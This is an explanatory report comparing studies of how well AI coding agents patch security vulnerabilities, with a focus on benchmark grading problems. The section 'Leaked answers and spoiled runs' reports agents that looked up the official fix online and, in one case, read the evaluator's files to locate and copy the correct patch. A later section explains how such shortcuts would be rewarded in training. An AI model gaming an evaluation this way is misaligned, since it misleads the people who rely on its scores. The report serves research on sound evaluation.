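Finally, they prepared a reference patch for each task by hand, starting from the developers' fix and removing anything unrelated to the flaw. They dropped tasks where the supposed fix did not address the root cause. For example, ARVO listed a commit to the graphics library Skia as a security fix, but the commit had only changed the format of the fuzzing inputs, so the old PoC stopped working while the flaw remained.

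This process produced 213 tasks from 32 projects, over five times as many C and C++ flaws as experts had written by hand for the AI Cyber Challenge. It also guarded against memorisation, as the share of patches above the DiffBLEU threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the three agents from the earlier comparison. Less memorisation explains only part of this drop, because about 40% of their patches edited entirely different places from the reference patch and so scored zero. Still, recited fixes can't have raised the PatchBench scores by much.

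### Checking patches on harmful and harmless inputs

To collect test inputs, Shen and colleagues fuzzed each vulnerable program in two ways, for ten minutes each. Directed fuzzing starts from the PoC, follows its path through the program and then branches off, so it produces many inputs close to the flaw. Undirected fuzzing explores the program more widely. Directed fuzzing found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for undirected fuzzing.

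The team ran all these inputs on the vulnerable program and on a copy with the reference patch. The crashing set contains the original PoC and the inputs that caused the reported crash only in the vulnerable program. The harmless set contains the inputs that caused no error in either program.

To pass security validation, an agent's patch must stop every input in the crashing set from crashing the program. Semantic validation requires the patched program to run the harmless inputs without any sanitizer error, produce the same output on them as the reference version, and pass every unit test that the reference version passes. Unit tests are a project's own tests of individual parts of its code.

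The output can be a decoded value, a parsed document or the contents of a file, depending on the program. To avoid false alarms, the team ran the reference version three times on each input and discarded any input whose output varied. Fuzzing also produces a lot of nonsense inputs, which some programs reject at once. For the chemistry library RDKit, the team therefore wrapped each harmless input in the smallest valid molecule file so that the program would process it.

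The reference version is a better standard than the original program because the original may produce wrong output. Unpatched mruby produced incorrect results for some harmless inputs, and a good patch has to change those results.

### How the patches failed

The team tested 11 combinations of model and agent software. None had web access, and most had a $5 limit per task. Each agent had the source code, the PoC, the sanitizer's report, and commands to compile the program and replay the PoC. The team instructed each agent to fix the root cause and keep the program working correctly.

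Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first. It stopped the original PoC in 97.2% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 59.2%. About 207 of its 213 patches stopped the PoC, but about 81 of those were not valid. About 33 of the 81 failed because another input still caused a crash. The other 48 or so stopped every crashing input but failed semantic validation.

Across all 11 combinations, the average success rate was 83.1% when judged by the PoC alone and 45.3% with all the checks. Testing only the PoC inflated the score by a factor of 1.83.

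The real number of incomplete patches may be even higher, because an attacker can search for longer than twenty minutes and more deliberately than a fuzzer. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) used an agent to attack patches for 101 known vulnerabilities. In 41% of runs, the agent found another way to exploit the same vulnerability after the patch had blocked the first one.

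Of Codex's 81 invalid patches, 41 added an overly narrow check near the crash. In RDKit, for instance, Codex enlarged one list just before the point where the program wrote past its end, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into different lists. Claude Code and OpenHands made this kind of mistake about as often.

Other patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did. Assimp, a library for loading 3D models, had a loop that skipped a face of a model without updating its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which changed the number of faces in the finished model. In nDPI, a network analysis tool, Buttercup deleted the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections. Overly strict checks were less common.

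Comparing outputs caught mistakes that all the other checks missed. Without this comparison, the agents' scores would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that all were wrong. Fifteen fixed the wrong part of the program, and three rejected valid inputs.

The team reviewed the Codex patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% of them, about nine, left part of the root cause in place. Wang and colleagues also warn that tests that replay inputs can miss an incomplete fix, because the flaw may remain reachable by a path that none of the inputs take.

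### Stronger and weaker models

Shen and colleagues tested six models, one stronger and one weaker from each of three companies. They ran them all in OpenHands, an open-source harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Using the same harness makes it easier to see what the model itself contributes. The last column of the table shows what share of the patches that stopped the PoC failed another check.

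| Model in OpenHands | Stopped the PoC | Passed all checks | Stopped the PoC but not valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (stronger) | 98.1% | 58.2% | 41% |
| GPT-5 (weaker) | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (stronger) | 93.0% | 47.9% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (weaker) | 85.9% | 38.0% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (stronger) | 77.9% | 44.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (weaker) | 57.7% | 31.5% | 46% |

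The stronger model from each company had a rate of valid patches between 10 and 16 percentage points higher. For the two OpenAI models, the PoC test shows almost none of this difference. GPT-5 stopped the PoC in only four fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but produced 34 fewer valid patches. A team that only replays the PoC might reasonably conclude that GPT-5 is good enough, even though more than half of its patches that stop the PoC are wrong.

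Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest score in the table, but many of its failures are easy to spot because, in about 90 tasks, its patches did not stop the PoC. So a defender using a weaker model needs the additional checks most when the model is already good at stopping crashes.

The test did not include a restricted model, so these results don't show how much one would help. Performance can depend on the agent software as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in Codex and OpenHands, but Claude Opus 4.8 produced valid patches in 56.8% of tasks in Claude Code and 47.9% in OpenHands.

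The specialised systems from the AI Cyber Challenge did worse than the best general-purpose agents, even with new models. Atlantis reached 48.4% with up to $20 per task, Buttercup 42.7%, and Theori's RoboDuck 29.6%. Shen and colleagues attribute this largely to rigid designs. For example, several of Atlantis's agents follow fixed steps that compensated for earlier models' poor planning but now hinder newer ones. In 23.5% of tasks, Buttercup produced no patch because its search tool could not find the relevant code.

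All 11 combinations failed on the same 67 tasks. Each of the other 146 was solved by at least one combination. That is 20 more tasks than Codex solved on its own, so combining agents could help here, as it did in Atlantis.

Spending more on a single agent made little difference. The team raised the limit from $5 to $25 per task for the best agent from each model family. Codex improved from 59.2% to 61.5%, or about five more tasks, and made no further progress after $15. Claude Code gained 1.4 points and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 2.3. At the higher limit, very few runs ended because the money ran out. The larger budget probably helped little because, once the PoC stops working, the commands the team supplied give the agent no sign that anything is still wrong.

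### How far the results apply

PatchBench covers only C and C++ programs, and only flaws that a sanitizer can detect. A missing permission check, for example, causes no crash and would not qualify. The tasks are also harder than typical bugs. All of the developers' fixes in PatchBench are away from the crash stack, compared with fewer than a third in SEC-bench. The 59.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would fix an ordinary vulnerability. About two fifths of Codex's apparently successful patches on PatchBench were wrong, roughly twice the share that Team Atlanta found for the best agents on more varied flaws.

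All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, a setting that limits how long a model reasons before it acts. Higher settings might have produced better patches. The study received gifts from OpenAI, whose model ranked first, but the tests are automatic and the team has released its code.

Another limit is that Shen and colleagues treat their reference patch as the standard of correct behaviour. There may sometimes be more than one sensible way to handle an unusual file, and a patch that handles the file differently from the reference would fail. They found no such case in the 18 patches they reviewed by hand, but the review covered only one agent.

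Defenders have no reference patch for a new vulnerability, but they can still fuzz around the PoC and test a generated patch on the crashing inputs they find. For harmless inputs, they can compare the patched program with the unpatched one. If the two behave differently, the patch may have broken something, or it may have corrected an old mistake, as it should in mruby. Someone who knows the program has to decide which.

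*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that covers more kinds of software. It contains flaws of 185 types, planted in real projects in eight programming languages. The agents received no PoC and had to find the flaws before fixing them. A patch passed if it blocked a set of hidden attacks and preserved the program's functions. All the models ran at high reasoning effort.

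Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of attempts, at an average cost of $1.85, and GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6%, at four cents per attempt. The models ran in different harnesses, and attempts blocked by a safety filter counted as failures, so these scores do not measure repair skill alone.

Given four attempts per task, DeepSeek's model fixed 73.6% of the tasks at least once, close to the 79.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Four attempts would cost only about 16 cents, but a defender with a new vulnerability would not have the hidden tests that showed the researchers which of the four patches worked.

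## The Northwestern study: judging patches by the maintainers' own tests

In October 2026, Le and colleagues at Northwestern University published a study that used maintainers' tests to grade AI agents' patches. Someone who knows the program chose the inputs for these tests, whereas PatchBench uses fuzzed inputs.

The team collected 112 old security bugs from 84 open-source projects. Of these, 62 were in Go, 25 in Rust, and 25 in C or C++. The team took only bugs whose fix came with a meaningful test, and only projects that compile and run their tests in under half an hour, so the collection probably favours well-maintained projects.

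### Four checks and a bug in PHP

After an agent finishes, an automatic evaluator rebuilds the program with the patch. It then runs the PoC ten times, because some flaws cause a crash only occasionally, for instance when two parts of a program use the same data at once. The patch fails if the flaw causes even one crash. Next, the evaluator runs the project's regression tests, then adds the maintainers' tests and runs the suite again. Before accepting a bug into the collection, the team confirmed that the maintainers' patch passed all four checks.

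A bug in PHP, a language that runs many websites, shows why the last check matters. PHP's `range()` function lists the values between two ends, so `range(1, 4)` gives 1, 2, 3, 4. The ends can also be text, such as two letters. If one end is a number and the other is text, PHP should convert the text to a number. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should therefore count down from 9.9 to 0.9 in steps of one, but according to the public bug report, it crashed PHP.

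PHP labels every value internally with a number for its type. To decide whether both ends were text, the old code added the two labels and compared the sum with twice the label for text. Some mixed pairs reached that total as well, and PHP then tried to read text from a value that contained none. Here are two ways to stop the crash:

```
Maintainers' patch:  if either end is not text, count in numbers
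Defensive patch:     just before reading text, if either end is not text,
                     stop with an error
```

Both patches pass PHP's regression tests, but with the defensive patch, `range(9.9, '0')` produces an error instead of the list specified in PHP's manual. The maintainers' test makes this call and checks for the exact list, so the defensive patch fails. The patch makes the same mistake as the over-strict fix to the photo program. Yu and colleagues discuss the same bug and show that an AI repair system wrote such a patch.

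### Results for three Claude models

Le and colleagues ran three generations of Anthropic's models in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Each agent had the source code, a description of the bug, and instructions for building and testing the program, but no PoC.

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed regression tests | Passed maintainers' tests | Bugs where the patch stopped the PoC but failed the maintainers' tests |
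|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC failed the maintainers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the regression tests, so those tests caught few of these failures.

From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the PoC rate rose by 12.5 percentage points and the rate on maintainers' tests by 16.9. These figures don't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that the models got better at stopping PoCs much faster than at satisfying maintainers. The PoC rate will soon be of little use for comparing models, because it is close to its maximum even though four in ten bugs still lack an acceptable patch. The study ran each model only once per bug, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

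### What the agents were told

The team repeated the Sonnet 4.0 run without the build and test instructions. On the C and C++ bugs, the PoC rate fell from 92% to 72%. Each C or C++ project has its own procedure, and an agent that can't work it out can't test its patch. The instructions made little difference for Go and Rust projects, which nearly all use standard commands that an agent can guess.

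The 20-point difference amounts to five bugs out of 25, in a single run. The number of C and C++ patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from seven to nine. Still, two companies could report quite different scores for the same model just because one put the build commands in the prompt.

Supplying the PoC had a similar effect in Go, where it is a short program that shows which function to call and how. With it, Sonnet 4.0's patches stopped the PoC for 59 of the 62 Go bugs, up from 43, but only four more patches passed the maintainers' tests. In C and C++, where the PoC is usually an unreadable file, supplying it changed neither rate, perhaps because the bug description already included the sanitizer's report.

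### Leaked answers and spoiled runs

Le and colleagues also gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, some set-ups in which the answer was within reach.

In one case, web search was on, as it is by default. The bug was in a Go package for compressed files. The agent's first four actions after reading the description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the maintainers' fix. It later cited the page in its report.

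Another set-up included the full change history of bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug description mentioned an earlier, related bug, and the agent looked up that bug's fix and followed it almost line for line. A human developer would probably have done the same, and it is good practice in ordinary maintenance, but a score that includes such patches doesn't measure how well the agent can repair a new flaw.

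In the third, the agent could read the evaluator's files. It opened a configuration file that gave the location of the correct patch, and its edits to PHP were identical to that patch.

Maintainers' tests can't catch this kind of copying, because a copy of the maintainers' fix passes them. In the main experiments, the team therefore cut off internet access, deleted the project's history and kept the evaluator's files out of reach. The team also surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets. Five were in use with AI agents, and all five lacked at least one of these protections. SEC-bench, for example, comes with each project's full history. If nobody removes it, a model that produces a near-copy of the developers' patch may have looked it up rather than recalled it from memory.

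The set-up can also fail a good patch. Before running a command, Claude Code uses a smaller model to check whether the command is safe. The team's system had no connection to that model, so each request hung for about two minutes before Claude Code timed out and ran the command anyway. Delays on 15 commands would use up the study's usual limit of 30 minutes per bug. Large projects were hurt most because they need the most commands, and in the results the delay looked like a weakness of the model being tested.

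In another case, an agent correctly fixed a flaw in Fiber, a Go web framework, and extended an existing test to cover it. The evaluator recorded a failure because it could not add the maintainers' test, which changed the same lines. Conflicts like this can arise in up to 32% of cases. The team now restores the original test files before adding the maintainers' versions.

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests asking vendors of repair tools how they counted timeouts and errors in the test system. Runs that researchers exclude also matter, as in the data from 1Password, a password manager company.

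### Wrong grades as training data

A wrong grade does more harm if a company uses the results to train its next model. In reinforcement learning, for example, the company rewards a model for attempts that pass a test, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in those attempts.

If a company had rewarded every Opus 4.7 patch that stopped the PoC, 33 of the 101 rewarded patches would have failed the maintainers' tests, which means they probably hide a flaw or break something. Rewarding the leaked answers would teach a model to search for the official fix, which doesn't exist for a new vulnerability. The Fiber case would instead penalise an agent for a correct fix and a useful test.

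The argument is plausible, though Le and colleagues did not train a model to measure this effect. These grading errors consistently favour the same shortcuts, so more training would strengthen the habit of taking them, whereas random errors would partly cancel out over many examples. A benchmark's owners can correct a bad score by running the test again, but a habit from training stays in the model until somebody notices it and trains it away.

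### Why patches fail the maintainers' tests

In March 2026, Yu and colleagues published a larger comparison of the same kind, covering 209 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. It is not fully independent of the Northwestern study, because two of its six authors worked on both and its 20 projects include all ten of the Northwestern study's C and C++ projects.

The Northwestern study tested three repair systems, PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-Agent, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, and gave every combination five attempts per vulnerability. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the regression tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the maintainers' tests.

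The failures were concentrated in certain vulnerabilities. For 28% of the vulnerabilities in the study, the systems made up to 30 attempts and produced patches that passed the basic checks, but none that passed the maintainers' tests.

A little over half of the 1,250 rejected patches changed the right part of the program but broke a rule about how it should behave, like the defensive patch to PHP. About two fifths changed a different function from the one the maintainers had fixed. In Python, for instance, a program could delete a required list of fields and then create an object that needed it, which caused a crash. The maintainers made Python refuse to create the object. The AI system instead added a check where the crash happened, so Python could still create invalid objects.

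The few remaining patches were in the right place and followed the program's rules but were badly written. One patch to LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, had to detect when adding two numbers gave a result too large to store. It did the addition and then checked whether the result had become smaller. In C++, a compiler may assume that such an overflow never happens and delete the check, so a patch that looks right to a reader may do nothing in the finished program.

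### Java patches from a single prompt

In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) tested a much simpler way of using a model, generating five patches for each of 64 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. One run timed out, leaving 319 patches. The prompt named the type of vulnerability, included the vulnerable code, and asked for a corrected version that kept all the original functions. The model could not search the project, compile its answer, or revise it after a failed test.

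| Result | Patches |
|---|---|
| Secure, and all tests passed | 79 (24.8%) |
| Still vulnerable, but all tests passed | 33 (10.3%) |
| Secure, but some tests failed | 1 (0.3%) |
| Still vulnerable, and some tests failed | 164 (51.4%) |
| Did not compile | 42 (13.2%) |

More patches failed on security (197) than on function (165). These counts are a better guide to the difference than the study's average scores of 0.25 for security and 0.83 for function, which make it look much larger. A patch scores either 0 or 1 for security, but its function score is the share of tests it passes. Most of those tests have nothing to do with the flaw, so a program with no patch would score 0 for security and nearly 1 for function.

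The 33 patches that passed every test but left the vulnerability in place are the most dangerous, because a team that ran only its ordinary tests would accept them. The share was largest for permission flaws, at 7 of 20 patches.

Al-Maamari also argues that adjusting a failed patch is unlikely to help, since almost no patch came close to a perfect overall score. The way the study calculates that score makes near misses almost impossible, however:

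```
overall = 0.5 × security + 0.5 × function    (0 if the patch does not compile)
```

A patch that leaves the program vulnerable can't score above 0.5, even if it is one character away from correct. Agents improve their patches by using error messages to revise them, but the study didn't give the model that chance.

For that reason, 24.8% is a poor estimate of what an agent can do. The study also used a small, fast model, which the paper calls Gemini 2.0 Flash in the introduction and Gemini 3.0 Flash when describing the experiment. Claude Code did far better on the Java flaws in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, though that study checked patches less strictly.

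Infinite loops were the easiest common type of flaw in this study, with 45% of patches correct. In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, all the finalists failed on four infinite loops. The study's prompt contained the faulty code, so the model did not have to find the loop. None of the 40 patches for input validation flaws worked. Fixing these flaws requires knowing which inputs the program should accept, and the code alone often doesn't show that.

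### When a sound fix differs from the maintainers'

A patch may fail a maintainers' test just because its author chose a different reasonable design. In the photo program, the root-cause fix refuses a file whose stated length is too large. Another sound fix would display the ten bytes actually there. Both remove the vulnerability, but the second would fail a test that requires the program to refuse the file. Some real tests are even stricter. Yu and colleagues reproduce one for the image tool Exiv2 that compares the program's output and error messages with a stored copy, so a patch could fail because it words a message differently.

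This objection doesn't apply to the PHP bug, because the manual says what `range()` should do. It is harder to tell how many of the other failures it explains. Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 rejected patches with the maintainers' versions by hand and sorted them by type of mistake, but they had no category for valid alternatives. They also treated a patch as missing the root cause if it changed a different function from the maintainers' patch, which is often but not always true.

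Research on ordinary software bugs gives some idea of how hard it is to judge patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 29.6% of patches that had passed a popular benchmark behaved differently from the developers' fix. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Wang and colleagues describe expert review as usually reliable, which seems optimistic for cases like these.

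At least one security benchmark, PatchEval, has had its tests corrected for this reason. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* that some of the tests had depended too closely on how a particular patch worked. In July 2026, they released revised tests for 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. These check whether an attacker can still exploit the flaw. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 83.9% of them, well above the 60.7% for Opus 4.7 in the Northwestern study. But the models, languages and bugs all differ, so the gap doesn't show how many valid patches the maintainers' tests reject. The revised tests are also stricter in some ways, and a few of the projects' official patches may not pass them.

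Maintainers' tests can also be too lenient. When Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that had passed, they found 10.1% were workarounds that left the flaw in place. Some reserved far more memory than the program needed, and others deleted the safety check that had stopped the program. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for ordinary bugs, which rejected 19.8% of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted.

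The maintainers' tests reject some good patches and accept some bad ones, so the pass rate is neither a lower bound on the patches' true quality, as Le and colleagues recommend treating it, nor an upper bound, as Yu and colleagues treat it. A failure is still a good reason to read the patch closely.

A patch can be tested by attacking the patched program, without judging the patch's design. Whenever their attacking agent found a new way around a patch, Iranmanesh and colleagues gave it to their repair agent and had it try again. Their two measures of how many held-back attacks a patch blocks rose from 78.1% to 84.7% and from 42.1% to 62.5%. However, a patch that removed `range()` from PHP would still pass such a test, because the test only checks whether attacks fail.

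How much a failed maintainers' test matters also depends on what the patch is for. Le and colleagues call a fix that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people will believe the problem is solved. That warning is fair for a permanent patch. But if attackers are already using a flaw, a company may reasonably accept a few broken calls to `range()` for a week, as long as somebody keeps the bug report open until a proper fix arrives.

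## The 1Password experiment and the dispute over its results

In August 2026, 1Password published an experiment that tested how well AI agents patched recent bugs, sometimes after giving them wrong information. Its main finding, that only 26% of the patches were clean fixes, spread quickly through the security press. A month later, Trail of Bits called this figure misleading. Using a different measure, it pointed out that 86% of the patches written under better conditions in the same experiment had stopped the exploit supplied with the bug.

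### Six recent bugs and 6,480 patches

The study was the first from Off-by-1 Labs, 1Password's new research unit. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. ("FLAWED" is short for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".)

| Software | What an attacker could do | Severity out of 10 |
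|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain extra privileges from an ordinary account | 7.8 |
| Google Chrome | Escape the browser's sandbox, with some action by the user | 8.3 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | Run code after logging in | 8.8 |
| Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
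| Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent | Run code by slipping instructions into text the agent reads | 10.0 |

All six bugs became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026. Hoodlet, the head of the lab, said in October in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that the team chose recent bugs to keep the models from reciting memorised fixes. The team also wanted bugs serious enough that defenders would be in a hurry and might turn to a model.

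Each official fix had to change several files, functions or code paths. This makes the bugs harder than most in Shi and colleagues' collection, where the median fix changes a single file.

The team ran GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, both with verified access. The agents worked in three modes: one allowed a single attempt at a patch, one let them revise the patch using a validation script, and one let them explore freely. For each bug, the team also wrote nine prompts that imitated different developers and tool reports. Some gave accurate information, while others gave the wrong cause or the wrong fix.

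```
3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 attempts = 540 patches per model and bug
540 × 2 models × 6 bugs           = 6,480 patches
```

The team then checked the agents' logs and excluded 400 attempts in which the agent seemed to have looked for the official fix. That left 6,080 patches, which one person would need about two years to review at the pace of the reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The team therefore used models to grade each patch against the official fix. The model that wrote the patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the team averaged the results.

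### What the graders reported

The graders placed each patch in one of five groups:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and kept normal behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fix it | about 49.4% |
| Fixed it but added a new vulnerability | about 2.4% |
| Did not fix it and added a new vulnerability | 2.1% |

The first two figures come from 1Password's blog post about the study, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The post gives a combined figure of 53.9% for the other three outcomes. The 2.1% comes from the security training company SANS, and the two approximate figures follow from the study's total of 4.5% for new vulnerabilities.

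Patches in the second group rejected valid inputs, for example, or changed how a program parsed expressions. Some replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones, which lets through any harmful value missing from the list.

Even some of the successful patches were fragile. More than a third of the patches in the first two groups blocked the attacker's route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. Spring AI, for example, passed text from users to an expression evaluator, a component that works out the value of a formula. This evaluator could also run other code, so an attacker could send a formula containing commands. Both models often "escaped" certain characters in the user's text, marking them so that the evaluator treats them as plain text. That stops the formula in the PoC, but another formula might still get through. A sound fix replaces the evaluator with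 a restricted one that can't run such commands.

1Password reports on its *Off-by-1 Labs* page that 17% of patches fix the vulnerability robustly. This matches about two thirds of the 26%, so it seems to include only patches that were both clean and robust.

An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including the agent's own validation. At a 26% success rate, the model fees come to roughly $10 per clean patch. Finding out which patches are clean costs more. Wheeler quotes the paper's argument that anyone who understands a vulnerability well enough to judge a patch could usually have written a good one. Reviewers would then spend most of their time rejecting bad patches.

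That argument is strongest when a person has to read every patch. But a team can first discard the patches that fail the PoC, the project's tests or a round of fuzzing. The reviewer then reads fewer patches, though the bad ones that remain are the hardest to spot.

### The effect of wrong guidance

1Password reports a clean-fix rate of 31% for agents given only carefully checked, correct information about the bug and its fix, and 15% for agents given incorrect information about the cause or the right kind of fix.

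Davi Ottenheimer's criticism of the study, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), cites the original paper and gives 65.0% and 15.2% for the same comparison. The figures for wrong guidance agree, but those for correct guidance are far apart, and 1Password's current post doesn't include the higher one. The figures may be based on different definitions of a fix or different groups of prompts. Until 1Password explains the difference, it is safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on its size.

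The direction of the effect is credible because the same graders judged both sets of patches, so their mistakes should partly cancel out. Even Ottenheimer accepts this finding. It matters in practice because defenders sometimes give agents wrong information. A code scanner may misidentify the cause of a warning, or one agent may pass a mistaken diagnosis to the next. Defenders should therefore check the diagnosis before asking an agent for a patch.

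Mierczuk and colleagues believe from experience that human developers would have a good chance of noticing the bad advice. Ottenheimer points out that they did not test this. Correct advice helped, but by 1Password's own figures, more than two thirds of the patches written with it were still not clean.

### What 26% and 86% measure

Trail of Bits published its reply, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, in September 2026. Trail of Bits objects mainly to the conditions behind the 26%. In two of the nine prompts (22% of the data), the researchers told the agents to apply the wrong fix. In one of the three modes (36% of the data), the agents could not build or run the program. Few teams would work this way, and including more of these runs lowers the average.

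Trail of Bits considered the 3,067 patches from runs in which agents could run code and had not been told to apply the wrong fix. Of these, 2,634 (86%) stopped the exploit supplied with the bug.

If 15% of the patches from the two misleading prompts were clean, the published figures imply that about 29% of those from all the other prompts were. By this rough estimate, leaving out the misleading prompts raises the overall clean-fix rate by only about three percentage points.

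The ban on testing may have done more damage, but there is a limit to how much:

```
Clean patches in the whole study:           26% of 6,080  = about 1,580
If all of them were among the 3,067:        1,580 / 3,067 = about 52%
Stopped the exploit but were not clean:     2,634 − 1,580 = at least 1,050
As a share of those that stopped it:        1,050 / 2,634 = at least 40%
```

By the study's own grades, no more than about 52% of the patches written under better conditions were clean. At least two fifths of the patches that stopped the exploit had another flaw, and the true share is probably higher because some of the clean patches must have come from the other runs. Codex had a similar share of wrong patches on PatchBench, even though that test used a newer model and entirely different checks.

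Trail of Bits acknowledges that stopping one exploit does not prove the vulnerability is fully fixed, and Wheeler calls the 86% far too generous as a repair rate. The 86% figure shows that an agent that can test its work usually stops the attack it has been shown. The 26% figure is closer to measuring what a maintainer wants, but it averages over good and bad working conditions. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a well-equipped agent would correctly fix an ordinary vulnerability.

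The 26% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only six bugs, whose clean-fix rates ranged from 3% to 60%. Trail of Bits calculates a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a different six bugs of the same kind could easily have moved the average by ten points in either direction. Running each combination 20 times doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the attempts all involve the same six bugs.

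Trail of Bits also criticises the prompts that included an exploit, because they told agents to stop once their patch defeated it. The graders then marked patches down for leaving open paths that the exploit did not use. This is unfair as a test of what the models can do, though it shows what happens when a developer gives such an instruction. Clearer instructions might have helped, but probably not enough, since the agents on PatchBench often fixed only the symptom despite being told to fix the root cause.

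The last objection, that GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and Opus 4.8 at high, seems weaker because these are the default settings, which many developers never change. The settings do make the study a poor guide to the best these models can do, and both companies have since released stronger models.

### Errors in the grading

Mierczuk and colleagues checked some of the models' grades by hand. When a model graded its own patches, its choice among the five outcomes matched the human reviewers' 65.9% of the time. Its grades matched theirs 87.7% of the time on whether the patch fixed the original vulnerability, and 70.5% of the time on whether the patch added new bugs. The two models assigned different outcomes to 36.8% of the patches.

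The study's most reliable result is therefore that about half the patches left the original vulnerability in place. The 26% figure is less certain because it also depends on the graders noticing new bugs and changes in behaviour.

The official fix for the Linux bug, which the graders used as their standard, contained an off-by-one error, meaning it counted one too many or one too few. The kernel's maintainers corrected the error in their next change, but the graders had only the faulty version, so a patch with the same error looked correct. According to Ottenheimer, 248 of 783 patches repeated the error, and the graders caught it in 24. Mierczuk and colleagues found the rest by comparing the patches with the corrected fix.

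The Chrome vulnerability was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. About 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved this error into another function. The graders passed many of them as clean.

The graders were also sometimes too strict. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on ActiveMQ patches penalised a change in the program's behaviour that was needed to fix the flaw.

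Ottenheimer and Trail of Bits both use these grading errors to argue against the 26%, but on balance the errors probably made it too high. Correcting the ActiveMQ verdicts could add at most about 1.3 percentage points to the overall rate, since ActiveMQ accounts for about a sixth of the data. The 224 faulty Linux patches that the graders missed could subtract up to 3.7 points, and the Chrome patches would lower the rate further. Ottenheimer also concludes that the study overcounted clean fixes. The bad working conditions, however, made the models look worse than they are.

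Ottenheimer also accuses 1Password of disinformation because the team published the 26% on the first page despite having documented these errors further on. The company should have put the warning next to the number. But the team reported its own mistakes and released all 6,480 patches, which let its critics check them, so deliberate deception seems unlikely.

### The freenginx patch

The paper also includes a case study of two patches from Patch the Planet, a project in which OpenAI and Trail of Bits help maintainers fix open-source software. Mierczuk and colleagues present them as AI-generated fixes with faults that their tool would have helped to find.

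In its reply, Trail of Bits discusses one of them, a patch for the web server freenginx. An agent wrote the patch under the direction of a Trail of Bits engineer. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists freenginx among the first 19 projects. The server can run small programs in the language Perl while it handles a visitor's request. Such a program can leave behind a callback, a piece of code for the server to run later. The original bug let Perl destroy the callback before the server used it.

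The agent's patch kept the callback alive for longer, which was the right idea, but it missed one of the three places where the bug could occur. It also caused a new crash:

```
1. The request times out before the server has run the callback.
2. The server closes the request, which can no longer be used.
3. The server then releases the callback.
4. Releasing it can run Perl code that still tries to use the request.
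5. The server process crashes.
```

Trail of Bits fully accepts this criticism. The freenginx maintainer rejected the patch and wrote a separate fix that covered all three places but caused the same crash, as the paper also reports.

The agent and the maintainer both checked that the callback would still exist when the server needed it, but overlooked what would happen if the server never needed it. Replaying the original PoC would not have revealed the crash, because the crash occurs only when a request ends early. An engineer had also checked the agent's patch before submitting it, so the case shows the limits of human review as much as those of AI.

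### How often people get it wrong

Ottenheimer's best objection is that 1Password gives no human baseline. Without one, readers can't tell whether 26% is worse than a developer would have managed on the same six bugs. Ottenheimer then claims that people score zero out of two in the paper, because the first official fix for the Linux bug and the maintainer's fix for freenginx were both faulty. But those two cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they can't serve as a baseline. For most of the other bugs, 1Password assumed that the official fix was right.

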